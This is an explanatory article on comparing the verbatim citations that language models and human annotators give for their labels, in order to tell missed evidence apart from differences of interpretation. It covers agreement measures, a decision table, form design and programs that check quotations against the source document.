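# Using citations of supporting text to trace why language models and human annotators disagree

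## What does a disagreement between a model and a human annotator leave unexplained?

When a person and a language model label the same document differently, the labels do not show why. One way to find out is to ask each to quote, word for word, the passages that support its label, and then compare the quotations. Matching quotations suggest that the person and the model interpreted the same text differently, while different quotations suggest that at least one of them overlooked relevant text.

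Annotators are people who read documents and give each one a label, which is a decision recorded in a fixed form. For example, someone who wants to know how many AI companies promise outside testing of their models could collect the companies' safety policies and have annotators label each one "yes" or "no".

Annotators work from a codebook, a document that defines each label and what it includes and excludes, usually with examples. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, studied a codebook with twelve labels for news reports of political violence in Pakistan, among them riot, assassination, terrorism and a residual "other". A codebook seldom contains everything its first users knew, because coders train together, argue over hard cases and settle on conventions that nobody writes down. Tai and Li cite a codebook that sorts statements about European summits by who gets credit or blame.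 After several rounds of training, its original coders reached 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Independent coders who worked from the published codebook reached about 0.43. A model with the codebook in its prompt is in much the same position as those independent coders.

Researchers use models for this work mainly because hand-coding a large collection costs too much. Developers also use them to grade the output of other models. A model judge applies a rubric to an answer and returns a verdict, much as an annotator applies a codebook to a text. According to *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), human experts remain the gold standard for this grading but are prohibitively expensive and slow. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) lists some known weaknesses of model judges. They favor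 text that they generated themselves, and a judge can reproduce its own scores consistently while agreeing poorly with people.

How well models match human annotators depends on the comparison. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 models and three doctoral students label 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. In the seven studies where the students agreed best, their average alpha with one another was 0.61, and every model except the oldest agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. In software engineering, by contrast, He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, found that the best model judges from earlier studies scored below a held-out human rater tested in a comparable way on three benchmarks. Both results leave many mismatches that somebody has to decide how to handle.

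### Scoring agreement

A model's score normally comes from comparing its labels with reference labels, the human labels treated as correct. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of documents on which the two labels match. When one label is rare, percentage agreement can be high by chance alone. If two annotators each pick 5 of 100 policies at random to mark "yes", they will still agree on about 90 of the 100.

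Cohen's kappa corrects for that luck. The standard definition, as *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) gives it, is:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed proportion of agreement. Pₑ is the proportion expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Kappa is 1 when the labels always match, 0 when they match as often as expected by chance, and negative when they match less often. Kappa can be low even when annotators usually agree. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), human experts agreed on 92.6% of their annotations but had an overall kappa of 0.067, because most labels were "correct", which made chance agreement very high.

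Suppose now that a person labels 100 safety policies, 50 "yes" and 50 "no", and that two models label the same 100.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both "yes" | 30 | 50 |
| Person "yes", model "no" | 20 | 0 |
| Person "no", model "yes" | 0 | 20 |
| Both "no" | 50 | 30 |
| Observed agreement (Pₒ) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Chance agreement (Pₑ) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Suppose a human annotator and two models each judge whether 100 items are commitments. The human answers "yes" to 50, and each model agrees with the human on 80. Model A answers "yes" to only 30, because it answers "no" to 20 items the human counted as commitments. Chance agreement is then 0.5 × 0.3 for "yes" plus 0.5 × 0.7 for "no", or 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. Model B has the same kappa but answers "yes" to 70 items, including 20 the human rejected. Kappa therefore doesn't show that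 one model finds far more commitments than the other. It also doesn't show who is right. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) points out that agreement measures accuracy only if one annotator's answers are treated as the truth.

The four counts in the table show the direction of the errors but not their cause. Model A's twenty wrong "no" labels might all be for policies that mention outside testing once, in an appendix. The counts would be the same if those policies instead said the company "may invite" outside testers, and the person read this as a commitment but the model did not.

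Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, try to explain the errors behind the single score by giving a new pair of human annotators the same instructions as the model. Where these annotators make the same kind of error as the model, the researchers attribute part of the model's error to the task. For instance, if the humans err on 10% of items and the model on 30%, the formula attributes 10/(10 + 30), or a quarter, of the model's errors to the task and the rest to the model. This is useful for deciding whether a task suits a model at all, but it is an estimate over the whole collection and cannot be used to determine what went wrong with any particular document.

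### Causes of a single mismatch

At least five things can put two different labels on one document, and they call for different repairs.

The simplest cause of disagreement is missed evidence, where one side overlooked a relevant passage and would change its label if shown it. The testing commitment in the appendix is an example. The remedy is to show the passage to whoever missed it, for example by splitting long documents into parts or improving the search step that selects text for the model. Rewriting the definition of "commitment" would not help.

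In a difference of interpretation, the model and the human annotator consider the same relevant passages but choose different labels. *Validate Your Authority* (2026) reports an example from a test of how well models classify a later court's treatment of an earlier decision. The model labeled the precedent *In re Matthews* as "criticized or questioned", while the reference label was "not followed". Both labels fit, because the later court described the rule as producing "unintended and inequitable results" and then declined to follow it. The annotation scheme lacks a rule for which label takes priority, and adding one can help considerably. For one of their 14 tasks, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, and agreement among the three humans rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also improved, although two small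 ones did worse with the longer instructions.

Sometimes the annotator reads the text correctly but records the wrong label. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) asked paid online workers to judge whether web pages would help a person who wanted to adopt a dog. One worker marked a page "Definitely Not Relevant" but cited a passage about dogs needing homes and their adoption fees. A second worker reviewed the judgment and concluded that the first had made a slip. In such a case, only the label needs correcting.

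Outside knowledge is harder to spot because it leaves no trace in the document. In the same dog-adoption task, a worker rated another page "Definitely Relevant", but the reviewer lowered the rating because the site was Australian and the searcher was probably in the United States, though the description of the search did not mention a country. Models also make assumptions, often based on the names of the labels. To check for this, Tai and Li replaced the names with codes such as L001 and ran the annotation again. On some tasks, people may rely on outside assumptions more than models do. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) found that human annotators replaced detailed written rules with intuition, while models kept closer to the text of the rules. The remedy is to state what an annotator may assume.

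Finally, the reference label may be wrong, in which case changing the model to fit it raises the model's score but makes its labels worse. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes an audit of cybersecurity test questions on which at least half of the models gave the same answer and that answer differed from the official one. An automated checker examined 998 of these questions and found the official answer wrong in 238 and right in 653. Because the questions were picked for disagreement, the error rate in the full benchmarks is presumably much lower. In a far smaller review, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) attributed 10 of 20 disagreements over software permissions to the human, 8 to the model and 2 to ambiguity.

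These causes overlap. A reference label may well be wrong because the person who set it missed a passage or made a slip. Still, choosing the right repair matters. Tai and Li's model did poorly on government attacks on civilians, but they left that codebook entry unchanged. When they read the documents, they found that nearly identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses had different reference labels. New wording could not have made the model match labels that contradicted each other.

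Rereading the documents does not always explain a disagreement. In a pilot study, McDonnell and colleagues collected workers' judgments on 70 web pages. The workers agreed with one another and with a member of the research team, but all of them disagreed with the official judgments. The team examined the official judgments closely and never found an explanation. They suspected that they might have resolved the matter if the original judges had left supporting excerpts.

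### Citations and explanations

A citation is a passage quoted word for word from the document to support a label. Studies of search engines and text classification usually call it a rationale. In a free-text explanation, annotators instead give their reasons in their own words. A program can check whether the words of a citation appear in the document, but no comparable check exists for a free-text explanation such as "the company seems open to scrutiny". Citations from two annotators are also easy to compare, because both come from the same text.

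Excerpts can't convey some of the reasons behind a label. The reviewer who objected to the Australian website explained the objection in free text, and no excerpt could have shown the assumption about where the searcher lived. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, report that some workers asked for a comment box for this sort of reason. They also explain that one good passage can establish that a page is relevant, but an irrelevant passage can't establish that the rest of the page is irrelevant too. Some workers who had chosen "not relevant" typed "N/A" instead of giving an excerpt. It is possible to ask for both forms, as in the legal test that included *In re Matthews*, which required the model to supply its reasoning along with a verbatim excerpt.

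The practice began as a way to train classifiers with less data. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) worked with movie reviews that were positive or negative overall. One of them highlighted the phrases that supported the label in each of 1,800 reviews, between eight and nine per review on average. For every highlighted phrase, the team made a copy of the review without it and trained the classifier to be less confident about the copy than about the original. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. Marking the phrases roughly doubled the annotation time for three of the four annotators they timed and more than quadrupled it for the fourth.

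Zaidan and colleagues, who were not trying to diagnose disagreements, found a few cases in which two annotators highlighted some of the same words in support of opposite labels. One such passage began "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together". It contains a complaint and a compliment, and the annotators evidently gave them different weight.

McDonnell and colleagues used the idea to check annotators, where earlier work had used it to train classifiers. They recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, to rate the relevance of 700 web pages to a search on a four-point scale. They collected five judgments per page under each of three designs, about 10,500 in all. In the standard design, workers gave only a label. In the rationale design, they also pasted in an excerpt of two or three sentences. In the two-stage design, a reviewer saw the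 first worker's label and excerpt and either confirmed the label or changed it.

Requiring an excerpt improved the labels even when the researchers ignored the excerpts. A single worker's label matched the official relevant-or-not judgment 65% of the time in the standard design and 80% in the rationale design. Agreement among workers rose from 0.61 to 0.79, measured by a version of kappa for more than two annotators. In the two-stage design, reviewers corrected 82% of the first workers' errors and introduced no new ones.

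In the best-known result, workers who had completed at least 20 tasks took an average of 29 seconds when they had to supply an excerpt and 27 when they didn't. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that a careful judge has to find the supporting passage anyway, so pasting it in adds little time. But these experienced workers were only 8% of the total, though they produced about half of the judgments, and newcomers took longer to get up to speed when they had to supply excerpts. Supplying one short excerpt is also less work than marking the many highlights in the movie-review study, which may explain much of the difference between the two findings.

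*The Many Benefits of Annotator Rationales for Relevance Judgments* (McDonnell, Kutlu and colleagues, 2017) is a shorter account of the same experiment. The 2020 article also checks whether experienced workers alone explained the gain in accuracy. In the 43% of the data that survived a loss of files, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 74.7% among inexperienced workers and from 63% to 78.5% among experienced ones. Kutlu and colleagues caution that equal pay for both designs may have affected the comparison. In 2016, discarding judgments whose excerpts resembled nobody else's raised the accuracy of five workers' combined labels from 92% to 96%, but in a 2018 study of crowd and expert judges the same filter lowered accuracy.

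## How do citations sort a disagreement into missed evidence or different interpretation?

To label a document, an annotator first finds the passages that bear on the question and then applies the codebook to them. The annotator can miss evidence in the first step or interpret the same passages differently from another annotator in the second.

In a constructed example, an AI company has a 12-sentence safety policy, and a codebook asks, "Does the company commit to outside testing before every release?" Sentence 4 reads, "We will seek outside testing of our models before release." Sentence 11 reads, "Minor updates are exempt from outside testing." The other ten cover other matters, such as internal testing and outside financial audits. In the first stage, an annotator has to notice sentences 4 and 11. In the second, the annotator has to decide whether "will seek" is a commitment and whether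 a minor update counts as a release.

Koreeda and Manning (2021) separated finding evidence from interpreting it in *ContractNLI*, a dataset of 607 non-disclosure agreements. They paired each contract with the same 17 statements, such as "some obligations survive termination." A label records whether the contract supports the statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. For the first two labels, the dataset also marks the sentences or list items that serve as evidence.

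One experiment tested how much the first stage, finding the evidence, mattered by giving two models only the marked evidence and asking whether it supported or contradicted the statement. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 88.3% to 91.8% and the larger one's from 89.9% to 90.8%. Both got much better at recognizing contradictions. They still got 8% to 9% of the answers wrong with the right text in front of them, so better searching could not have prevented those errors. These models are far weaker than current ones. The experiment also removed all the distracting text, so it may exaggerate what a model would gain from seeing one missed passage.

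### What would change the label?

Nobody can observe the two stages directly, so it helps to define each cause by a counterfactual, meaning what would happen if the conditions were different. Suppose the model took account of a set of passages A, the human took account of a set B, and they chose different labels. Now show both of them all the passages in either set, written A ∪ B, and ask again. With two possible labels, there are four outcomes:

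- Only the model changes its label. The model had missed evidence.
- Only the human changes. The human had missed evidence.
- Neither changes. They interpret the same passages differently.
- Both change, so that each now gives the label the other gave before. Each had missed evidence, and they also interpret the combined passages differently.

The last outcome shows that the two causes can occur together. If a codebook has three or more labels, the model may also switch to a new label that still differs from the human's, which again suggests both causes.

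Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021), in *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, came close to testing whether people change their answers when shown evidence they missed. Their team answered up to 15 questions about each of 200 machine-learning papers, such as whether the people who labeled the training data had received instructions. On average, all the labelers gave the same first answer only 48% of the time. The team then met to discuss the disagreements. Most arose because some members had missed information that others had seen, and those who had missed it usually changed their answers once told. Different readings of the same text were less common, especially after the first few weeks.

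This is the team's own description, without a count of cases. The task also made missed evidence more likely, since the answer to a question could be anywhere in a long paper. A labeler who changed an answer in a meeting may have been deferring to the group or to its leader, who had the final say.

Sometimes labels differ without a real disagreement. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, annotators often accepted one another's answers as equally correct. Their answers matched exactly on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After the annotators corrected errors and set aside these compatible answers, agreement was at least 72% for every question. So it helps to check whether the codebook allows both labels at once before looking for a cause.

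### Citations as a substitute for asking again

Asking again about every disagreement takes time, and the original annotators may have left. Comparing citations is a quicker way to estimate whether either side would have changed its label if it had seen the other's evidence, because annotators supply citations while labeling and a program can compare them. The comparison treats the passages each side cited as the passages it considered. Researchers can later check the most important cases by asking again.

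In Case A, the model and the human both cite sentence 4 of the constructed policy, but the model answers "yes" and the human answers "no". Because the two sets of citations are identical, showing A ∪ B to both gives neither any new evidence and should change neither label. The diagnosis is therefore a difference of interpretation. The shared citation also locates that difference in sentence 4, where the model probably read "will seek" as a commitment, while the human read it as a promise to try.

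When the model and the human annotators interpret the same text differently, the codebook needs a new rule, for example that a promise to "seek" or "aim for" testing counts as "no". Whoever runs the study must choose the rule, since the citations don't show which interpretation is right. Both the model and the annotators should then receive the rule and relabel every policy with similar wording, including those they agreed on.

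*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* reports a result that supports checking the codebook before attributing a disagreement to model error. Subject experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that different models labeled alike, but only 60% on texts that the models labeled differently. If several models and several people split over "will seek", the wording or the rule is probably the cause.

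Comparing citations also can't reveal a passage that both sides missed, such as sentence 11 in Case A. If minor updates count as releases, the exemption in that sentence makes "no" the right answer whatever "will seek" means. The human would then be right, but for an incomplete reason.

In Case B, the model cites only sentence 4 and answers "yes", while the human cites sentences 4 and 11 and answers "no". The two sets of citations combined contain nothing new to the human, so only the model has a reason to change its answer. The diagnosis is that the model missed sentence 11.

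The first step in repairing Case B is to check whether the model received sentence 11, since a search step or a length limit may have removed it. If the model did receive it, the next step could be to prompt the model to look for exceptions before answering. Koreeda and Manning found that 44% of the contracts they examined had at least one exception like this one, separated from the general rule it qualified, sometimes by pages.

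The diagnosis in Case B could be wrong for two reasons. The model might still answer "yes" when shown sentence 11, because it doesn't classify a minor update as a release. That would be a difference of interpretation, and the codebook would need to define "release". Or the human might have answered "no" based on sentence 4 alone, like the human in Case A, and cited sentence 11 only as extra support. Showing sentence 11 to the model would then make the two labels match, but the human and the model would disagree over "will seek" again on the next policy without an exemption. Asking the human for a label based on sentence 4 alone would show whether this is the case.

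O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, resolved disagreements caused by missed evidence differently from disagreements over interpretation. Three of the researchers labeled 30 conversations between programmers and a chatbot, looking for requests that assumed the chatbot had abilities it lacked. Two disagreements arose because someone had overlooked part of a conversation, and the team settled them quickly without changing the codebook. Others arose because one researcher applied the label "Algebra" to requests for an equation, while the other two reserved it for requests to solve one. The team resolved these by adding an exclusion to the codebook.

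The researchers later used a model to label the full collection and found that it applied the definition of "Internet Access" too literally. It left the label off when a user supplied a link without telling the chatbot to open it, although the researchers meant to include such cases. They rewrote the prompt and ran the model again, which added the label to 105 conversations and removed it from 14. They reached these diagnoses by reading the conversations, comments and model output, and did not formally compare citations.

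### The decision table

The same reasoning extends to other combinations of citations. Each column of the table depends on which side would see something new if both received all the cited passages. "Same citations" means that both sides cited the same passage or passages. The overlap formula determines how much two quotations must share to count as the same.

| | Same citations | One set contained in the other | Partial overlap | No overlap | One side cites nothing |
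|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Labels agree** | Probably the same reading, though both may share an error | The side with fewer citations may have missed a passage that didn't affect its label, or left out extra support | Probably some shared grounds; the other passages may be extra support or errors | Two good reasons, two errors, or one of each | One label has no stated support, or rests on the absence of relevant text |
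| **Labels differ** | Difference of interpretation, or a slip in recording the label | The side with fewer citations probably missed evidence | Either cause or both; each side has something to show the other | Each side may have missed evidence, or they may understand the question differently | The side without citations probably missed evidence, unless it saw the passages and judged them irrelevant |

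*Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) includes a case in which annotators cited the same words but chose different labels. The annotators read a short text and judged whether a statement about it was true, false or possibly either. They also highlighted the words that mattered and explained their choice. One text described a "metaphor" devised by a manipulator, and the statement said the manipulator had created a "simile". Three annotators highlighted only those two words and chose three different labels. One thought every metaphor is a simile, another that the manipulator could have created a simile as well, and the third that the two are different figures of speech. Showing them one another's highlights would have changed nothing, because they disagreed about what the words meant. The way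 to fix this would be to define the terms.

The same pattern occurs in professional work. Cochrane reviews, which pool the results of medical trials, rate each trial's risk of bias and give the text that supports the rating. *Disagreements in risk of bias assessment for randomized controlled trials* (Yao, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared the ratings of 78 trials that appeared in more than one review of research on high blood pressure. Two reviews quoted the same passage from a trial report, which said that patients were "placed at random" into two groups, and both noted that the report didn't describe the method. One rated the risk as low because the groups were similar at the start, and the other rated it as unclear. A rule on whether similar groups can make up for a missing description would resolve this disagreement.

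In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) asked two specialists in human rights law to predict the outcomes of court cases and highlight the facts behind each prediction. The specialists said afterwards that they might have selected the same facts but interpreted them differently, and so predicted different outcomes.

Matching citations are less informative when the labels agree. *LiTEx* (2025), a study of written explanations, shows that people can choose the same label, highlight the same words and still explain their choice differently. In the constructed policy, two annotators might both answer "no" and cite sentence 4, one because it says "will seek" and the other because it doesn't say "every release". They would disagree about a policy that fixed only one of these faults.

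When the labels differ and the citations overlap only partly or not at all, each side can check evidence that only the other cited. Suppose the model cites sentence 4 and a sentence about tests by company staff, while the human cites sentences 4 and 11. The question is about outside testing, so the sentence about staff tests gives the human little reason to change their label. Sentence 11 could change the model's answer. If it doesn't, the two probably interpret sentence 4 or the word "release" differently.

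When a model and a human annotator cite passages that don't overlap, they may be answering different questions. Jiang and colleagues describe a statement that a commentator had a large following among pundits because of his position on air strikes. Some annotators judged whether he had a large following, and others judged whether his position on air strikes was the reason. Similar differences over the main point appeared in 28 of their 122 items. Annotators search for evidence based on how they understand the question, so different interpretations can also produce different citations. Splitting the statement into two questions in the codebook could prevent this particular confusion.

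Researchers tend to overlook labels that agree for different reasons, because there is no disagreement to investigate. Suppose the model and the human both answer "no" to the question about outside testing. The model cites sentence 4, because it doesn't count "will seek" as a commitment, and the human cites the exemption in sentence 11. Both reasons are good. Now suppose both answer "yes", the model because of the tests by company staff and the human because of the outside audits of the accounts. Neither passage concerns outside testing of models, so both answers rest on errors. A score based on labels would count both pairs as successes.

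Annotators often cite different text even when they agree on the label. Jiang and colleagues measured agreement between annotators' highlights using Krippendorff's alpha, which averaged 0.22 across all annotators and only 0.25 to 0.31 among those who chose the same label. For one item, everyone chose the same label but agreement on the highlights was 0.08. Some of this was noise, since annotators could drag the cursor across whole clauses when only a few words mattered. With agreement this low, a difference in citations doesn't by itself show that someone missed evidence.

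In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared annotators' labels with their reasons by sorting their written explanations into eight types of reasoning. In Jiang and colleagues' data, the types of reasoning matched about as well when four annotators split two against two on the label (0.60) as when all four agreed (0.62). In a second dataset, the gap was wider (0.56 compared with 0.76). Agreement on a label can therefore be a poor guide to agreement on the reasons for it.

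The same problem affects the choice of a model. *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of six systems with the human labels and evidence in the contract dataset. It scored the systems' citations from 0 to 1, combining the share of the cited text that humans had marked and the share of the human-marked text that the system had cited.

| System | Labels matching the humans' | Citation score |
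|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before further training | 74.7% | 0.493 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.1% | 0.594 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.8% | 0.493 |

GPT-5.2 matched more of the human labels than the other two models, but its citations scored no better than those of the much smaller Qwen model. Someone who needed citations that a lawyer could check might prefer Claude Sonnet 4.6 despite its lower accuracy. The citation scores don't show how often a model gave the correct label but cited different evidence from the humans, because wrong labels also affect the scores. For example, a model that wrongly answers "not mentioned" cites nothing and so misses every passage the humans marked.

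Sometimes one side cites nothing. For example, an annotator who answers "no" because a policy never mentions outside testing has nothing to quote. If the other side has cited passages, we can check them for evidence the annotator missed. Yao and colleagues report a trial for which one review said the source of funding was not reported and rated the risk of bias as unclear, while another said the drug company AstraZeneca had paid for the study and rated the risk as high. If the trial report did name the company, the first reviewers missed it, and showing them the passage should settle at least who paid.

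An annotator may also have read the passages and judged them irrelevant. One of the human rights specialists highlighted nothing for 6 of 76 pairs of a case and a legal article, because she found no relevant facts. The other highlighted nothing for 3 of those 6. For the remaining 3, the first specialist could reread the passages that the second highlighted. Where neither highlighted anything, there are no citations to compare, so somebody has to reread the case.

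## How should citations be collected, checked and compared?

A model and a human annotator who receive different instructions may cite different passages even if they read the document the same way. Suppose the prompt asks the model for one quotation, while the human is asked to mark everything relevant. On the constructed safety policy, the model might cite sentence 4 and the human sentences 4 and 11. Under the decision table, it would look as if the model missed sentence 11, but it may have stopped after one quotation because the prompt asked for only one.

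### Designing the form

The simplest safeguard is to have people and models fill in the same form. *Evaluating generative AI for qualitative data extraction in community-based fisheries management literature* (Spillias, Ollerhead and colleagues, 2025) compared how well people and models extracted information from 33 papers. For each of 11 questions, both had to give a short answer and at least one supporting passage. The human team first tried the questions on three papers, discussed where their interpretations differed, and added clarifying notes. The models' answers helped the team spot unclear wording, but the team didn't adjust the questions to make the models agree with the people. Doing so would have removed some of the disagreements they wanted to study.

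Using the same form is a convention, since the fisheries team didn't compare it with using different forms. The evidence that models need detailed instructions is better. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) asked two models to mark errors in 84 computer-written texts, such as weather forecasts, and scored the overlap with the researchers' own marks from 0 to 1. Without the detailed guidelines, Llama 3.3's score fell from 0.20 to 0.11 and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.25 to 0.20. Not asking the models for a reason made little difference, and adding five worked examples raised Llama's score but lowered DeepSeek's.

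Models and annotators should each cite evidence for the label they chose. Many datasets instead give annotators the correct label and ask them to find support for it. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023) avoids this on the grounds that people often make mistakes when they explain other people's choices. In two of its three tasks, *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) asked models for evidence only when their label was correct. That suited the paper's question, but anyone studying disagreements needs citations for the labels that look wrong.

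The next choice is whether to collect one quotation or all the relevant ones. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a collection of seven datasets with human-marked evidence. It distinguishes sufficient evidence, which is enough to justify a label, from comprehensive evidence, which is everything that supports it. Several of the original datasets had only sufficient evidence, so the team paid for comprehensive marking of some test documents.

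Comprehensive citations are better for finding missed evidence, because a document may contain several passages that would each justify the label. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 on 300 items from each of five datasets. In the dataset about medical trials, the researchers looked at cases where the models had cited little of the evidence that humans had marked. After the researchers deleted the human-marked evidence, the models still chose the correct label in about three quarters of these cases, evidently because they had other passages to rely on.

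Even a request for all supporting passages can miss a passage that the model took into account but that counts against its label. For example, a model that answers "yes" to the question about outside testing wouldn't be expected to cite sentence 11 as support, because the exemption counts against "yes". The model may still have taken the exemption into account but not classed minor updates as releases. A second field for passages that count against the chosen label would distinguish this case from an oversight. None of these studies tested such a field, so it would be sensible to try it on a few documents first.

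### Before or after the label

Elbakian and Carton also tested whether a model should quote before or after it chooses a label. GPT-4 was more accurate on four of the five datasets when it chose the label first. The difference was significant on three of them: reading comprehension (89.7% versus 86.1%), scientific claims (87.0% versus 83.3%) and health questions (83.5% versus 78.3%). Gemini showed no significant difference. Both models are now old, so a study with a current model should try both orders on a sample.

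In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) had a small model give its label first, then varied whether it wrote its explanation before or after quoting its evidence. This made little difference to how much the quotes overlapped with human evidence. For human annotators, whether the label or the evidence comes first is a convention that varies by task. In Brandl and Eberle's datasets, annotators of movie reviews chose a label and then marked the evidence, while annotators of climate claims marked the evidence first. Brandl and Eberle prompted the models in the human order for each task but didn't compare the two orders.

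Asking for quotations can change the labels. When Elbakian and Carton required GPT-4 to give evidence before the label, its accuracy rose by 7.9 percentage points on the medical trials and 5.0 points on the health questions. The effect was small or negative on the other three datasets. The crowd workers in McDonnell and colleagues' experiment also labeled more accurately when they had to supply an excerpt. It is therefore risky to ask for quotations to support labels collected years ago. The annotator should label the document again, and the researchers should keep both labels to see whether the label changed.

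### When there is nothing to quote

A blank field may mean that no passage seemed relevant, that an annotator skipped the question, or that a model's output was cut off. In the fisheries study, people left the answer blank when a paper lacked the information, while the models had instructions to say they had found nothing. Elbakian and Carton used an empty list together with the label "no info".

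Other researchers remove cases that have no supporting text to cite. DeYoung and colleagues dropped the "not enough information" cases from a fact-checking dataset. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* excludes neutral sentences from its sentiment datasets, but still lets annotators answer "neutral" so that they don't have to cite evidence they don't see. A study of disagreements has to keep these cases because many "no" labels have no quotation to support them.

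None of these studies tested these conventions against an alternative. For the safety policies, the form could offer separate boxes for "I found no relevant passage" and "I found passages on the subject but none that supports the label", with room to quote the passages found. A program should record failed or incomplete model outputs separately and run them again.

*Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer* (2026) describes a form that combines several of these features. For each interview transcript, GPT-5.2 recorded whether a theme was present, how many times it came up, and the passages that mentioned it. The researchers could check the count against the passages to see whether the model had overcounted. They also ran every prompt twice and kept the results in separate columns. Repeated runs also help diagnose disagreements. If a model cites only sentence 4 on one run but sentences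 4 and 11 on the next, the missing citation on the first run is weak evidence that the model can't find sentence 11.

### How a model points to a passage

Human annotators can highlight a passage, but a language model has to identify it by generating text. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) compared three ways of doing this: reproducing the whole document with tags around the chosen passages, giving their numerical positions, and copying out only the passages. Tagging worked most consistently across four tasks but produced very long outputs. Character positions worked badly because models are poor at counting characters. Copying was competitive with tagging and required much less output.

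If a model cites a policy by copying the words "outside testing" and the policy uses them five times, a program can't tell which mention the model meant. Semin and colleagues built a task around repeated patterns and found that asking the model which occurrence it meant raised scores by about 30 to 50 points. Asking this had no clear benefit on two tasks in which the passages were mostly unique. In a policy, asking for whole sentences would avoid most of the ambiguity. Numbering the sentences and asking for both the number and the text would also let a program check one against the other. However, the researchers tested only numbers inserted before each word, which may have made the text harder for the models to process.

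### Checking that a quotation exists

Models sometimes alter a passage as they copy it, for example by correcting a typing error, changing the capitalization or tidying the spacing. In one example from Semin and colleagues, the input contained "Saint - Gaudens", with spaces around the hyphen, and the model returned "Saint-Gaudens". A program that looked for an exact match would reject this quotation even though the passage is in the input.

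Elbakian and Carton used exact matching and counted how often a model failed to return any valid quotation. This failure rate was below 5% on three datasets. On the medical trials, which had much longer documents, it was 40% for GPT-4 and 25% for Gemini. Exact matching can't show how many of the rejected quotations were invented and how many differed only slightly from the source text.

Some changes to quotations are ordinary editing. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) compares a model's quotations from parents and practitioners with those in a published analysis of the same material. The model shortened one quotation with an ellipsis. The human researchers also cut the original, added a comma and removed an ellipsis.

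To allow for such differences, a program first normalizes the quotation and the document, which means removing variations that don't matter. Spillias and colleagues removed punctuation, changed everything to lowercase and replaced line breaks with spaces. They then accepted a quotation if it passed any one of three tests:

- The document contained the normalized quotation.
- The quotation and the closest stretch of the document were more than 90% similar, character by character.
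- The cosine similarity of their word counts was above 0.5. This measure is 1 when two texts use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 when they share none.

Twenty-nine quotations failed to match. The researchers looked for each one by hand and found all but one in the papers, so it would have been a mistake to report 29 invented quotations.

A loose test can also accept a quotation whose meaning has changed, and this error is harder to detect. Suppose a model returned sentence 4 of the constructed policy as "We will not seek outside testing of our models before release." The added "not" reverses the meaning, but the sentence would pass both approximate tests because it is still about 93% similar to the original by characters and has a cosine similarity of about 0.95. Checking only the failures by hand, as Spillias and colleagues did with their 29, would not catch it.

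In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used stricter rules. They accepted quotations that matched the document exactly or after normalization. They also accepted quotations with an ellipsis if the document contained the fragments in the same order. The program ignored fragments shorter than ten characters and required at least two longer ones. The version with "not" would fail these rules. An ellipsis can still remove an exception from the middle of a sentence, so a person should check what it replaced.

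A reasonable procedure is to accept exact and normalized matches automatically, and to use approximate matching only to find the likely source of each remaining quotation. A person can then compare the quotation with that passage. Once they have found the source, the program should store the wording and position from the document, so that copying errors don't affect the overlap scores.

### Checking that a quotation supports the label

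A genuine quotation may not fully support the claim it is attached to. Zhang and colleagues asked 14 models to answer 222 invented clinical questions from four medical guidelines, and to attach a verbatim quotation to every claim. Another model then judged whether each quotation supported all of the claim, part of it or none of it.

Claude Opus 5 attached genuine quotations to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. Most of the other claims were partly supported. In one answer, the model advised a patient to start low-dose aspirin in week 12 of pregnancy. The quotation confirmed the dose and the purpose but didn't mention week 12. GPT-5.4 attached genuine quotations to 98.3% of its claims, and the quotations fully supported 75.6% of the claims.

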